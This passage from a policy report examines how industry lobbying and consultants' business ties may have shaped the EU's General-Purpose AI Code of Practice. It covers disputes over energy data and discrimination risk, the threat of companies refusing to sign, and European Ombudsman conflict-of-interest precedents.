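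Energy data remained in dispute after the Code was finished. The second draft asked providers to document the location of their training hardware, the energy consumed in megawatt-hours and the resulting emissions. The industry paper described such detail as a security risk. In 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into an exemption for energy data in the Code. The Ombudsman examines complaints of poor administration by EU institutions, and its findings are not binding. The exemption is consistent with what the industry had wanted, but, as with discrimination, this does not show who brought it about.

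### Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act?

The companies do not accept that they weakened the Act. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". If they were right, the chairs were correcting a mistake when they cut those requirements. The trade association CCIA Europe thought the chairs had not cut enough. In its *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the Code was published, policy manager Boniface de Champris said the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

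The complaint rests on a serious legal argument that a code explaining how to comply with a law should not add duties the legislature never adopted. The Verfassungsblog essay *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* takes up this argument. The industry paper on the second draft goes further and alleges that the chairs were reviving ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. The argument is most persuasive on external assessment. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but Recital 114, part of its explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing, as the paper on the third draft points out. A code that requires external testing removes that choice. However, signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can propose another way to comply.

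The argument is much weaker on discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions discrimination among the risks these models can create. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) therefore accuses the chairs of reading the Act too narrowly. It also rejects their claim that other EU laws would deal with the problem, because those laws do not cover risks to fundamental rights from the models themselves. Other civil society organisations protested to Virkkunen that the draft shifted responsibility for assessment to the companies that build products on these models.

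The companies' best reply is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and weak models can discriminate too. CDT answers with research on a dialect spoken in the United States, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If some forms of bias grow with scale, they can meet the Act's condition.

The chairs could therefore defend, under the law, both putting discrimination on the mandatory list in December and leaving it out in March, so the law alone cannot explain the change.

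### The threat not to sign

Companies could also refuse to sign the code, which gave them leverage even without access to the drafters. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous draft. A boycott would have embarrassed the Commission. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

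Most of these companies did sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only one chapter. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had raised the same objection to the second draft, and later concessions had not resolved it. Apple and Hugging Face, both reportedly invited to the provider workshops, are not on the list of signatories either, but the list doesn't include reasons.

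Meta's refusal to sign shows that at least one company meant its threat, which helps explain why the drafters took such threats seriously. Other large providers signed, and so accepted more than the industry had said it could, including mandatory external evaluation and harmful manipulation as a mandatory risk. It is unknown whether Google and Microsoft would still have signed if discrimination had been on the list of mandatory risks, because the chairs had removed it four months before anyone had to decide.

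## What the consultants' contracts and business ties show

On 2 July 2024, four weeks before the AI Office invited people to help draft the Code, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that external consultants would manage the process. The contract went to a consortium led by the French consultancy Wavestone, with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, as partners. The Commission hired them under a 2022 framework contract, which set the general terms and allowed it to order specific work later. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the consultants' ties to model providers should have ruled them out.

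### The ties

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone had announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant. Wavestone received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year Award" at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Earlier reporting had said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no model providers "among its clients".

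Both accounts of Wavestone could be true. If the French companies paid for the Copilot work, Microsoft was Wavestone's partner, not its client. This makes little difference to whether Wavestone had a conflict of interest, because a firm that earns money by installing Microsoft's products benefits when those products sell.

Intellera's tie comes from its owner, the consulting company Accenture, which bought it in April 2024. At the start of 2025, Accenture called itself "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, among others. Accenture also earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services, according to Kroet. Any check on Intellera for the 2022 framework contract came before the purchase, so the Commission would have needed to check again when it ordered the work on the Code.

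CEPS's corporate members include Apple, AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year plus VAT, and in return can join CEPS task forces on EU policy and have a say in what it researches. The fees give CEPS a reason not to upset these companies, but its income doesn't rise when their models sell better. This may be why the groups' later complaint, as Kroet describes it, alleged a direct commercial interest only for Wavestone and Intellera.

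It is also unclear whether a weaker Code would have earned the consultancies more money. Wavestone sold advice on complying with the AI Act, and demand for that advice grows when the rules are stricter. The consultancies' business ties gave them a reason to keep the technology companies happy, but the consultancies had other commercial interests too.

### What the consultants did

Insiders who dealt with the consortium told the campaign groups that it managed relations with stakeholders, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They said it also reviewed or summarised written comments to be used in the drafting.

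Summarising written comments gave the consultants the most room to influence the text. When they collected questions for a working group, participants could see the questions and vote on them, but readers could check a summary only by going back to the original comments. The consultation before the first draft brought in 427 submissions, according to Mateus Carvalho's correspondence with the Commission on AskTheEU, and the first draft brought in hundreds more. The chairs published their second draft only five weeks after the first. Whoever condensed the comments in that time had to decide which objections to report as widespread, which to leave out and how much of a technical argument to keep.

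The insiders did not tell the groups which rounds of comments the consortium summarised, or whether the chairs relied on the summaries. The chairs also heard from participants directly in meetings.

Wavestone could have filled some of these gaps, but it refused to describe its tasks, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers", and did not answer the groups' questions about conflicting interests. This privacy argument is weak because the customer was a public authority spending public money. Intellera and CEPS did not respond at all, and the Commission and the AI Office did not respond before the groups published. The Commission's later denial of favouritism was about access to the drafting. The groups told Table.Media, which covered their complaint in *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), that the Commission had also not answered their follow-up questions by early June 2025.

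### The legal test

The Financial Regulation governs how EU institutions spend their budget. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it requires the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" independently, impartially and objectively. The framework contract also required the consultants to prevent conflicts of interest. When the Commission requested bids for the work on the Code, it asked bidders to state whether they had a conflict of interest. The tender specifications excluded firms with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance".

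Under these rules, a commercial interest disqualifies a firm only if it endangers the work. The campaign groups left out this condition in their complaint, arguing that the Commission should reject any consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". The EU courts also ruled in 2007 that the Commission can exclude a bidder only if the conflict is "real and not hypothetical" (cited in European Ombudsman, 2020).

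Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, has co-written a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament. He told the campaign groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". He called the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view".

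Demmke also said it would be important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for a conflict itself. The answers matter legally as well as politically. He gave his opinion without knowing them, so his "not illegal" does not show that the Commission made the check the law requires.

### The BlackRock decision

The campaign groups cited a 2020 case in which the European Ombudsman examined a contract the Commission had given to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock was hired to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental and social goals. It had bid €280,000 for a job the Commission valued at €550,000, and had beaten eight other bidders. Members of the European Parliament and civil society groups complained that BlackRock managed large investments in fossil fuel companies and banks, which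 the new rules could affect.

The Commission replied that the study was largely technical, that BlackRock would not advise on future policy, and that the company had "very little discretion" in summarising and presenting its findings. BlackRock had also promised to keep its advisers separate from its investment business.

Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, was not persuaded. She accepted that any bidder may want to build a reputation and win more work, but wrote that a financial interest in the market the contract could affect was different, and could be enough to argue that the risk was real. In her view, even some discretion in summarising the findings created a "conceivable risk" that BlackRock would let its policy preferences influence the work. She said in her office's press release that the bid "should have resulted in significantly more critical scrutiny by the Commission".

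O'Reilly nevertheless found no maladministration. She said the Commission should have been "more vigilant", but that the Financial Regulation defined conflicts of interest too vaguely to help its staff in such a case. On the day the decision became public, Green members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to cancel the contract, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*.

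Her reasoning supports part of the case against the consortium. Wavestone and Accenture earned money from products made by companies that the Code addresses, and the insiders say that the consortium summarised comments, which requires discretion. But BlackRock wrote the study itself and had its own business at stake, whereas the chairs wrote the Code, and its duties fall on the consultancies' partners rather than on the consultancies.

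The Commission could no longer rely so easily on vague rules, because it had tightened its procurement guidance in August 2022. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023) describes the new guidance, which defines professional conflicting interests, explains when staff should reject a bidder, and lets them ask for more information. EU lawmakers later changed the Financial Regulation to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. The stricter guidance was already in place for the work on the Code, whichever version of the Regulation applied.

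The 2023 decision concerned a study of merger policy. The Commission had hired a consultancy for the study that had prepared merger applications for large companies, and at first it defended the choice. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in response to a complaint, the Commission ended the contract because people might perceive the study as biased. The Ombudsman therefore never ruled on the conflict of interest.

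A case from February 2025 is closer to the consortium's situation, because it also involved one member of a consortium under a framework contract. Tobacco manufacturers objected to an anti-smoking network's role in work on EU tobacco policy. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns*, O'Reilly sided with the Commission. The network's task was limited to providing access to experts and data, and its interest in reducing smoking matched the purpose of the contract. She also expected the Commission to check for conflicts again before each new contract under the framework.

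The Commission could use this decision to argue that preparing meetings and handling communications are limited tasks too. It would have more trouble arguing that the consultancies' interests matched its own, since Microsoft and Google were lobbying against parts of the Code. The requirement for a new check is also relevant to Intellera, which had changed owners since 2022.

### The complaint of June 2025

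On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced their complaint to the Ombudsman. They asked Teresa Anjinho, who had succeeded O'Reilly in the post in February, to examine the Commission's choice of consultants.

No public record of an inquiry into this complaint, or of a decision on it, has come to light. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* does not mention the complaint in its sections on integrity and contracts, but these cover only some of the 492 inquiries the office opened that year. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho named three ongoing inquiries about AI in 2026. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and the gap between the AI Act and the Code on energy data.

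The missing record does not mean that Anjinho found the allegation unfounded, because her office can also reject a complaint on formal grounds, for example if the complainant has not first tried to resolve the matter with the institution. The campaign groups had at least sent the Commission questions, and they say they received no answers. In the BlackRock case, the Ombudsman began with the Commission's failure to reply and then moved on to the contract itself.

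The inquiry into AI standards follows a different complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory submitted on 16 July 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The case concerns CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the harmonised standards for the AI Act, and does not cover the Code or its consultants. The group argues that the Commission has not required the two bodies to publish who sits on the responsible committee, and that large technology companies dominate it. Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission to reply by 15 January 2026.

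In July 2026 the two groups challenged another Commission contract by joining a complaint about consultants on hydrogen policy, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports in *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission*. This time the complaint went to the Commission's energy department.

### No traced effect on the text

The consultants' business ties gave them a possible motive to favour the technology companies, and summarising the written comments gave them an opportunity. Nobody has traced a changed sentence in the Code to either. The campaign groups could compare a company's request about discrimination with the chairs' edit, but they had no summary by the consultants to compare with the original comments.

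The consultancies could also have benefited without influencing the Code. O'Reilly pointed out that BlackRock might gain contacts and an inside view of EU regulation from its study. A firm that sells advice on the AI Act could gain the same from watching the chairs and the AI Office at work, which would give it a commercial advantage over its competitors.

To test whether the consultants influenced the text, someone with the right documents could check whether the consultants' summaries left out objections from civil society more often than objections from companies. The papers that Carvalho requested include the contract, progress reports and a final report, though these may not contain the summaries. None of the insiders quoted by the campaign groups described a comment that the consultants left out or distorted.
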